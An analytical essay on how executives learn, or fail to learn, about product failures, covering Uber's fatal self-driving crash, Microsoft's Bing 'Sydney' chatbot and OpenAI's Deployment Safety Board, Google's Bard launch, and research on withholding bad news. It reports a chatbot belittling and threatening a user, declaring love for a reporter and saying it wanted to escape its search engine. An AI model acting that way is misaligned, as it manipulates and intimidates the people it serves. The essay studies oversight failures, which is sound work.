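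If interventions came at random every 13 miles on average, a car would still have had about a 42% chance of completing Uber's 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe without one. Rehearsal could improve those odds, as Uber's truck division, Otto, had shown in October 2016 with a driverless beer delivery in Colorado. For a month beforehand, Otto ran trials on the same route for 16 hours a day. It made the delivery after five consecutive runs without an intervention, with state troopers surrounding the truck. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* quotes the transport researcher Steven Shladover as saying that such a demonstration "doesn't prove anything about the readiness of the technology".

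The ride also had to feel smooth. Uber counted "bad experiences", such as hard braking and jerks that might startle a passenger, separately from interventions that prevented a likely collision. In one week of March 2017, Anand reports, the cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route and 7 on another. Brad Templeton suggests in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, published on 4brad, that most people at a demonstration will forgive one stupid mistake by the car but not three.

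### From the target to the crash

In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It reported that in November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document about "rider-experience metrics". The unit was planning a big year-end demonstration in addition to Khosrowshahi's ride, and the document set a limit of one bad experience per ride for that demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

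The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the software worked by March 2018 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent the crash after that, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

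The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements at each switch, so it could not predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

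By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car could no longer stop before hitting Herzberg. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking as hard as the software allowed from that moment would have cut the impact speed to around 20 mph, which might have saved her life. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the others. Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving. Both companies gave the NTSB technical reasons unrelated to comfort, saying that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

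### Did the ride make the car more dangerous?

Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that a desire to impress Khosrowshahi partly motivated the decision on braking. The evidence is the two-day gap between the document and the email, and the opinions of some insiders. The email gave a different reason.

The engineers wrote that "these emergency actions have real-world risk" if the safety driver does not take over in time and other drivers are not paying attention. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may hit it. Uber's accident records make this worry plausible. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode before Herzberg's death. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.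 Uber also told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because of false alarms.

The timing may be a coincidence. An engineer who worked closely with the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, blamed poor communication, telling Business Insider that one team would not know that another had disabled a feature. With communication that poor, the engineers who wrote the email may have paid no attention to the product team's document. Uber also had commercial reasons to want a smoother car, whatever Khosrowshahi thought of it. Streetsblog (2018) relays a report that the company was rushing to offer rides to paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year.

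But the safety argument depended on an alert safety driver, and Uber had just made it harder for drivers to stay alert. In September and October 2017, it cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, who had to watch the road and record problems on a tablet. Some employees warned managers that a lone driver might lose concentration. Uber replied that the second person's job had been to collect feedback rather than ensure safety, but the NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection.

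The engineers could have sincerely believed that hard braking was dangerous and also known that a gentler car would please their boss. If so, the ride may mainly have made people less willing to question a change that already had a respectable justification. This is a guess about motives. According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi told staff that the investigation was not "a true reflection" of what had happened, although he also said "We have screwed up". The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB did not mention the ride in its findings or its statement of probable cause.

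### Passengers notice false alarms

Even a ride that had not been specially prepared would have given Khosrowshahi a lopsided view of the car's faults. A passenger notices whenever the car brakes for a shadow, but can't tell that it would fail to recognise a pedestrian if none appears during the ride. Making the car less sensitive therefore improves every ride immediately, while the added danger shows only in a rare emergency. Digital Trends' *Uber's self-driving cars have started picking up riders in Arizona* reports that the state's governor, Doug Ducey, thanked Uber for the "smooth ride" when he became the first person to ride in one of its cars there in February 2017. That ride could have been smooth because the car was driving well or because it was ignoring things.

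A manager at Uber did learn from a ride that nobody had prepared. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* reports that safety drivers in Pittsburgh complained of headaches in December 2017 because their cars kept braking hard for people on the sidewalk. One of them, Ryan Kelley, compared it to "being in a series of low-end collisions for three hours". Kelley says that Rob Shoup, the manager responsible for safety, accused the drivers of faking, which Uber denies. Shoup then rode in the car and felt the braking himself. He took the drivers off that route until engineers fixed the problem, and asked several teams to review it at once.

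This is good evidence that direct experience can prompt quick action, since the drivers' complaints alone had not stopped the testing. It also shows that the action can be closely tied to what the leader happened to feel. Shoup was right to spare the drivers, but the obvious remedy for painful braking is a car that brakes less, and he would not have learned from that ride how the car handled a pedestrian it failed to recognise. The episode also complicates the story of the November email, because some cars were evidently still braking hard weeks later. The change may not have reached them, or braking may have been painful without counting as an emergency manoeuvre.

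Chatbots have a similar asymmetry. An executive who uses one every day will notice when it refuses a harmless request, and may tell the engineers to make it refuse less often. The same executive will hardly ever make a request the model should refuse, so won't notice if the change has made it too compliant.

### What the warnings contained

Executives also had information that nobody had arranged to please them. A couple of days before the crash, one of the lead safety drivers emailed Meyhofer a long list of grievances about how the unit treated its drivers. The drivers were working long hours and didn't know what they were supposed to be testing. Their biggest complaint was the loss of the second person in the car. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* quotes a former engineer who said the drivers felt that "their feedback was not changing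 anything".

Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the road tests, had emailed a broader warning on 13 March, five days before the crash. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) reports that it went to seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and the vice president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the safety driver or the technology had performed poorly. He also warned that the safety drivers lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes.

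SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller as saying that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He thought that hitting something every 15,000 miles was far too often. The February rate is much higher than the NTSB's count of 37 accidents in about 18 months, probably because Miller also included damage that drivers caused while steering the cars themselves. He also complained that Uber had not properly investigated several near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*.

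Khosrowshahi could not have learned from an 11-mile ride how often the cars hit things, or whether anyone investigated the near misses. But an email is easier to put aside than a ride is to forget, particularly in a unit where software managers heard about hundreds of problems every week. Miller's warning also came only five days before the crash, which left very little time to act on it, and it is unclear whether Khosrowshahi had seen it by then.

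The reports that reached Uber's top executives seem to have been encouraging. Employees told Business Insider that Khosrowshahi was busy with crises elsewhere and was ready to believe Meyhofer's progress reports, even if they were sugar-coated. Days before the crash, Uber's executives left a summit about the unit "energized" and convinced that the company had to forge ahead, ABC15 reports. The planned ride would probably have reinforced that impression, but Uber took its cars off the road after the crash and the ride never happened.

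### If nobody had known the chief executive was coming

Khosrowshahi later drove and delivered for Uber himself, using the product as its ordinary users did, with no team preparing it for him. He told Fortune (2023) that he realised staff had taken no pride in the product for drivers "because very few of us drove". He sent engineers notes on what to improve and presented his findings to the company under the title "Why We Suck". This is his own account, and it concerns convenience more than safety.

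An unannounced ride in Tempe in early 2018 would have had some of the same advantages. Engineers could not have picked or rehearsed the route, and they would have had no reason to tune the car for it. Khosrowshahi might well have seen the safety driver take over at least once. He would have seen one person trying to watch the road and use a tablet, and could have asked why the car no longer had two operators. A policy of unannounced rides might have mattered even more than any single trip, because the team could have prepared only by improving the car it used every day.

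A ride would almost certainly not have shown the chief executive the failure that killed Herzberg, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before it happened. A safety driver also would not have watched television with the chief executive in the next seat. To discover such behavior, someone had to watch the recordings from the camera that Uber had pointed at each driver. On the fatal trip, the driver was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a driver, but their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

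## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022–2023

Microsoft's senior people also seem not to have read the company's own records of a product misbehaving. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become abusive. Eleven weeks later, in February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that soon treated a journalist in a similarly disturbing way.

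### A complaint that the support agent did not recognise

According to Gupta's post, Sydney turned rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." It called the idea of sharing screenshots a "futile and desperate attempt". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that these replies were authentic, but found them similar to those other users received in February.

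The support agent who answered on the forum had apparently never heard of Sydney and replied, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, seems to have known nothing about this. On 19 February 2023, while the new Bing was in the news, he wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He added that Microsoft had received "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. Parakhin later conceded that the analysis behind this claim seemed to have overlooked some cases.

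Parakhin may well have been sincere, because a count of zero complaints can also mean that users complained somewhere nobody was counting. If the agent reading the forum didn't connect Gupta's post with a product under test, the post could easily have been left out of the figures. Matsakis argues that executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts. She is less forgiving about their surprise, because in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay less than 24 hours after release, when it began posting racist messages.

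Some people at Microsoft may have known more than Parakhin did. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Star, that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix hostile responses dating back to November. If so, the information did not get as far up as Parakhin. Microsoft's own statement said that lessons from Sydney had "helped to inform" the new Bing and that the company was continuing to tune its techniques, which is too general to confirm Bloomberg's account.

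### What the leaders had tried

Direct experience of the new technology excited Microsoft's leaders. OpenAI showed the company a new model in the summer of 2022. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search and AI, later wrote that "seeing this new model inspired us" to explore building it into Bing, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* (2023).

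Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, have each described a personal test of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing. Nadella told Wired in 2023 that he had asked it to translate Rumi's Persian poetry into Urdu and then English, and was struck that it preserved what ordinary machine translation loses. Gates wrote in a March 2023 essay that he had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam without special training for it. He expected this to take years, but in September 2022, a few months after he issued the challenge, he watched the model get 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right.

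Nadella and Gates gave these accounts themselves, after the model had become a success, and people tend to retell the tests that impressed them. The two men may also have run other tests that went badly. Gates's exam was not an easy test, since he chose it expecting the model to struggle.

Still, both tests measured how well the model performed a clear task for a cooperative user. A model can pass a biology exam and still be abusive to a customer who taunts it. Abuse can also be slower to find: five minutes are enough to see that a translation is good, but hostility may appear only after an hour of conversation, which a busy executive has little reason to start. Two anecdotes can't establish that leaders mostly test what a model does well, but a leader deciding whether to build a product on a model will naturally start by asking what it can do.

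Microsoft's testers, rather than its leaders, had the job of looking for failures. In a submission to the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described several rounds of red teaming before Bing's limited release. Some testers attacked the system, and others played ordinary users to find problems that could arise without malice. Either the testers missed Sydney's hostility or they found it and Microsoft launched anyway. If Nadella's and Gates's stories are typical, the company's leaders saw the model's successes in person and learned of its failures, if at all, from other people's reports.

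### Two hours with a reporter

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the new Bing for two hours in February 2023. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reports that Roose came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". The newspaper put the story on its front page.

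Microsoft responded within days by limiting users to five turns per session and fifty per day, though it soon raised both limits slightly. Ribas explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to "a tone that we did not intend". The chatbot also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

The limit was crude, but Microsoft could impose it without understanding why the model turned hostile. It did nothing about hostility in the first five turns, and it interrupted people who were using Bing for long but ordinary research. It also closely targeted the failure Roose had made public, as one would expect if leaders restrict the kind of failure they have just seen.

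Embarrassment could explain Microsoft's response just as well. Roose's conversation was on the front page of a national newspaper, so the company would have had to act even if the transcript hadn't troubled its executives. Gupta's post had been public for eleven weeks without any visible reaction. That could be because executives respond to publicity rather than to transcripts, or because none of them had seen the post. Telling which would take an executive who had read Gupta's exchange in November, and none has come forward.

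Ratings would not have revealed the problem either. After a week of testing with users in more than 169 countries, Microsoft reported that 77% approved of the new Bing. Hostility in one of every 10,000 conversations would have lowered that figure by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Could a laboratory have found it?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he welcomed such a public discussion. Mollman reports that Scott said behaviour like this would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, said that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats Mehdi's remark as typical of companies that prefer to test their products on the public.

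Mehdi's claim is hard to dispute, because no product is perfect. Scott's is much stronger and, taken literally, almost certainly wrong. Roose needed only a computer and two hours, and any Microsoft employee could have had the same conversation. But laboratory testing lacks variety. A few dozen testers will not think of everything that a million users will try, such as teasing a search engine about a robot called Sofia.

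Gupta's post supplied that idea. A tester who had read it could have made the same comparison to the new Bing, threatened to report it and kept going to see what happened. Microsoft says the Indian chatbot ran on earlier models, which the company had begun testing there in late 2020. A fault in one model need not recur in the next, so Gupta's complaint didn't prove the new Bing would be abusive. But it was a good reason to check, particularly for Microsoft, whose chief technology officer had said the company had learned from Tay to solve such problems in advance.

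Scott was right if his claim is read narrowly, to mean that only real users could have found the problem. The Indian complaint fits that reading, because it came from Gupta, a member of the public, and not from a laboratory. But real users had already found the problem in a limited trial, which companies run to catch faults before a worldwide launch. At least in Gupta's case, the trial caught the fault, but the company's complaint handling failed.

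### The Deployment Safety Board and the Indian test

Which model was abusing people in India also matters because Microsoft may not have had permission to use it. The two companies had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. Staff wrote detailed accounts of how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included adversarial test results where they thought it appropriate. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as it worked in the product. Board members therefore judged models from paperwork, though some may have used them as well.

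Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times that the safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a quiet test of Bing in India in 2022, according to the version of the Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed that Bing was using an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began the test without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

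Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this in June 2024. He said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

Later accounts contradict Shaw on the main point. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified to the same thing in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

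It is still unclear whether GPT-4 generated the replies that Gupta posted, which called a user irrelevant and doomed. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for two years, and Gupta may have been talking to an older one. If so, the company's defence that the replies came from "earlier models" holds. If they came from an early version of GPT-4, that description was misleading, because Microsoft was about to launch a later version of the same model.

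If Kokotajlo's account is correct, it is the most troubling part of the episode, because people in a position to object would have heard about the strange behaviour and let the launch proceed. But his account was secondhand, and he didn't say whether anyone on the safety board had read the conversations or only heard that there was a problem. A member who knew only that Bing was "acting strangely" might have imagined wrong answers rather than threats.

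OpenAI also seems to have warned Microsoft directly about the risks of launching a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI had built the model and knew it better, but Microsoft controlled Bing's launch. ChatGPT was very popular and Google was the obvious competitor to target, so Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to go ahead despite the warning.

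### The argument over GPT-4 Turbo

The safety board came up again in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers used the company's treatment of the safety board as evidence that Altman could not be trusted.

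Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She said this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* describes a screenshot in which Altman attributes the same advice about GPT-4 Turbo to the lawyers, and reports that OpenAI's lead counsel denied it.

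Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, claiming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. This was a lawyer's argument, and Murati's testimony about what Altman told her doesn't prove it.

Murati mostly complained about how Altman managed people, and she did not present herself as alarmed by the model either. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. Yet when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, she wanted him to stay as chief executive and feared the company would fall apart.

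Altman could have sincerely believed the review was unnecessary, because GPT-4 had been public for months and a new version may have looked routine. There is no evidence that he reasoned this way, and even a modest update can change how a model behaves.

Campbell gave the best answer to that line of thought when she testified that the GPT-4 model tested in India "did not present a huge risk", but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still growing more powerful. In other words, a company should not let people skip a review because a model seems harmless, since they will still have the habit when a dangerous one arrives. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, was also asked about skipped reviews. Told to assume that Molo's version of events was true, he said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model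 turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports.

### What OpenAI's directors could check

OpenAI's directors had less direct contact with the models than anyone else in this account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released in November 2022 without any communication with them. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies, but Helen Toner, another former director, had said much the same two years earlier. In the interview that Fortune (2024) summarised, Toner also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to judge whether those processes worked.

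According to Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. An employee told another director about the unapproved test in India after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, has said that he approached a board member about the model's failures and discovered that this person had never tried it. Using GPT-4 for an evening would have taught that director something about how easily users could get around its safeguards, but not that the safety committee had approved one enhancement instead of three, or that people in India were already using the model. To learn those facts, a director needed the committee's records or a conversation with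 somebody other than the chief executive.

By 2023 the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman was telling them, according to Tasha McCauley, who resigned from the board after his return. Toner testified that no single event led to his dismissal and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The treatment of the Deployment Safety Board was one of the directors' grievances, but not the sole reason they fired him.

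Altman rejected this portrait under oath. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. This general denial did not resolve the specific question about GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor. Its lawyers also got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

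Several witnesses had reasons to remember events in a way that was unfavourable to Altman. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him and lost their board seats when he returned, Murati had founded a rival company, and Campbell had left after OpenAI dissolved her team. However, they described similar conduct from different positions in the company, and some, including Toner, had made their accusations well before the trial.

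The trial did not resolve whether Altman had misled Murati about the review. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had filed the lawsuit too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict the same day. The jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026).

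## What happens to testers' findings on their way up: Google's Bard and interviews with red teamers

OpenAI's directors could learn only what other people chose to tell them. Most leaders similarly rely on others to tell them about a model's failures, because the people who find those failures work several levels below them. Someone along the way may withhold or reword a finding, and the leader who receives it may still disregard it.

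### Why people hold back bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave 36 people a dummy task. While each of them worked, an experimenter came in to say that an absent participant should call home for good news or, in other sessions, bad news. An actor playing that participant then arrived. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 mentioned the message. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82% said so, but only 26% of those who had heard it was bad did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

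In a follow-up two years later, the reluctance depended on who was listening. 85% of participants told a returning bystander that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned came back, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. A tester might therefore describe a dangerous answer freely to a colleague but hesitate to tell the executive whose launch it threatens. Even moderate reluctance compounds in a hierarchy. If three managers in turn each had an even chance of passing a finding on, it would reach the top one time in eight.

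Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson in which people were slower to deliver bad test results than good ones only if they thought they were visible to the test-taker. This suggests that they were putting on a show of concern. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 out of 7 for a failing score and 2.27 for a passing one, and it was much more strongly related to fear of upsetting the friend than to fear of blame. Testers are rarely close friends with the chief executive, so fear for their careers may affect them more than fear of blame affected these students.

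These experiments probably exaggerate how often testers keep quiet, because reporting failures is a tester's job. Head and colleagues ran an experiment in which students played middle managers instructed to pass on budget decisions to subordinates. The students delivered bad news in person more often than by memo or telephone, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But a manager who has promised a launch date has more to lose when reporting a dangerous fault to a superior.

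Findings from workplaces are less clear-cut. The Decision Lab also summarises a survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani of more than 300 employees at a public utility. The survey distinguished between passing on only some messages, summarising selectively, withholding useful information and changing it. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported doing less of this. Senior managers can take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware that a large software project is going wrong, according to *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2004). *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) found that people who thought a project riskier were not necessarily more likely to say that someone ought to report its status.

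In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed an explanation that puts more of the responsibility on managers. They argued that employees stay silent when they come to share a belief that speaking up is futile or dangerous, and that managers encourage this belief when they fear criticism or assume they know best. A later research note, *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, called the theory promising but empirically untested.

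### Fear at Nokia

Timo Vuori and Quy Huy described something similar at Nokia, the Finnish company that dominated the mobile phone market before the iPhone. For a study published in 2016, they conducted 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts about the years 2005 to 2010. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed middle managers for results without revealing how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers feared their superiors and one another, so they held back bad news about the company's software. As a result, top managers overestimated what Nokia's technology could do.

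Vuori and Huy also found that many of the top managers lacked the technical knowledge to judge the software. Direct experience would presumably have helped a little. Anyone who used a Nokia phone and an iPhone for a day could notice the difference, but they couldn't tell from that whether Nokia's engineers could close the gap in a year. The interviews took place after Nokia had lost, when everyone knew the outcome and had reason to blame somebody else for it. Still, the middle managers were admitting to their own silence, which they are less likely to have invented because it reflects badly on them.

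### Google's staff try Bard

In early 2023, many Google employees complained openly about Bard, the chatbot the company built to compete with ChatGPT, so silence doesn't explain what happened there. Google announced Bard on 6 February. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then asked staff to "pressure test Bard" for two to four hours each, CMSWire reports.

Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) quotes employees' comments about Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and its answers on scuba diving drew a similar complaint. In February an employee posted to an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly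 wrong.

The comments show that the failures existed, and the word "regularly" suggests that at least one was easy to reproduce. They don't give a failure rate. People told to put a chatbot under pressure will report its worst answers, and most of the 7,000 may have read the post without trying the same questions. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

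### The evaluation that Jen Gennai changed

Jen Gennai directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles. In March, two of its reviewers submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block Bard's release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Fox Business's *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* later cited an anonymous former employee who said Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to leadership. That person may have been one of the earlier sources, so the third account adds little.

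Gennai responded by telling The New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that she had not made the decision alone. By her account, she escalated "the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. It told Fox Business that the former employee's claims were old, reflected one person's view and misrepresented how it launches products.

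In her reply, Gennai explained why the recommendation didn't belong in the document, and did not deny removing it. The dispute is over whether she made the risks look smaller. Both accounts could be true, because an editor can add risks to a list while making each one sound milder. Some corrections may also have been necessary. Even Fox Business's source, who was critical of Gennai, complained that many product reviewers at Google had no technical background.

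Even so, it was useful to know that two people whose job was to assess Bard thought it wasn't ready. Senior leaders could have read that assessment and overruled it. If they never saw it, they made the decision without knowing they were overruling anyone.

### What Google's executives knew

It is unclear whether the senior leaders read the reviewers' own words. The phrase "the resulting analysis" suggests that they received the version Gennai had revised. There is also no sign that they read the conversations about planes and scuba diving, although an executive could have done so because the message group was open to thousands of employees.

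Google's leaders certainly knew that Bard made mistakes. In its first public demonstration, it gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value (Search Engine Land, *Alternative facts?*). At a staff meeting before the launch, an employee objected that such models "are not good at ensuring their text is fact-based" and asked why Google saw search as the first big use for them. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the product, answered that "Bard is not search" and spoke of "the magic that we're finding in using the product" as a creative companion. He conceded, though, that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search (Fortune, 2023).

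Krawczyk answered a warning with his team's own good experience, much as we would expect if using a model makes leaders more dismissive. This is only one remark, made in front of colleagues to promote a product. He may have been right about brainstorming, but good brainstorming sessions don't show whether the same chatbot will endanger a diver.

The reviewers' original wording might not have changed the decision, because Pichai had set the direction in December. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, needed to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who considered product safety, to drop its usual caution. He made his staff spend a weekend preparing new slides for a council meeting. In a recording that the newspaper reviewed, Gennai recalled him telling the council,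 "This is the company priority," and asking, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai passed the message on to her own group that month. Bloomberg reports that she said a product might be ready to launch with a score of 80 or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, and did not have to reach 99%. Child safety still required 100%. So staff were under pressure from above before most of the test findings reached senior leaders, and anyone who revised a risk evaluation in March knew what the chief executive wanted.

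In 2020 Google held back Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, as too risky, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. It released Bard after ChatGPT had appeared, which fits the view that competition matters more than what leaders have seen or heard. The two decisions aren't strictly comparable, though, because Bard was a newer system and Google limited its release. But Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president in charge of search, testified in an antitrust case that the company had not rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. Search Engine Land found this hard to believe, because Google announced Bard less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event for the new Bing. Victor's *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* reports that managers tell staff to work at "Bard speed" and that legal reviews of new features can start and end in a day.

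Bard opened to some users on 21 March 2023. Afterwards, ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, which is one of the two beliefs that Morrison and Milliken thought would produce silence. Google had also put new rules on the mailing lists and channels where employees used to voice doubts. It said the rules were meant to reduce toxicity, but several employees thought the company was policing their speech. Leaders who overrule a forceful warning may hear fewer warnings next time, and could easily mistake that for progress. In 2025, OpenAI also went ahead with a launch despite its testers' doubts.

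### Red teamers in China

Google's reviewers worked for a large company with a formal process. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) looked at a wider range of workplaces in *Organization Matters*, interviewing 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding that late requires expensive rework and delays the launch, so managers have a strong reason not to want one.

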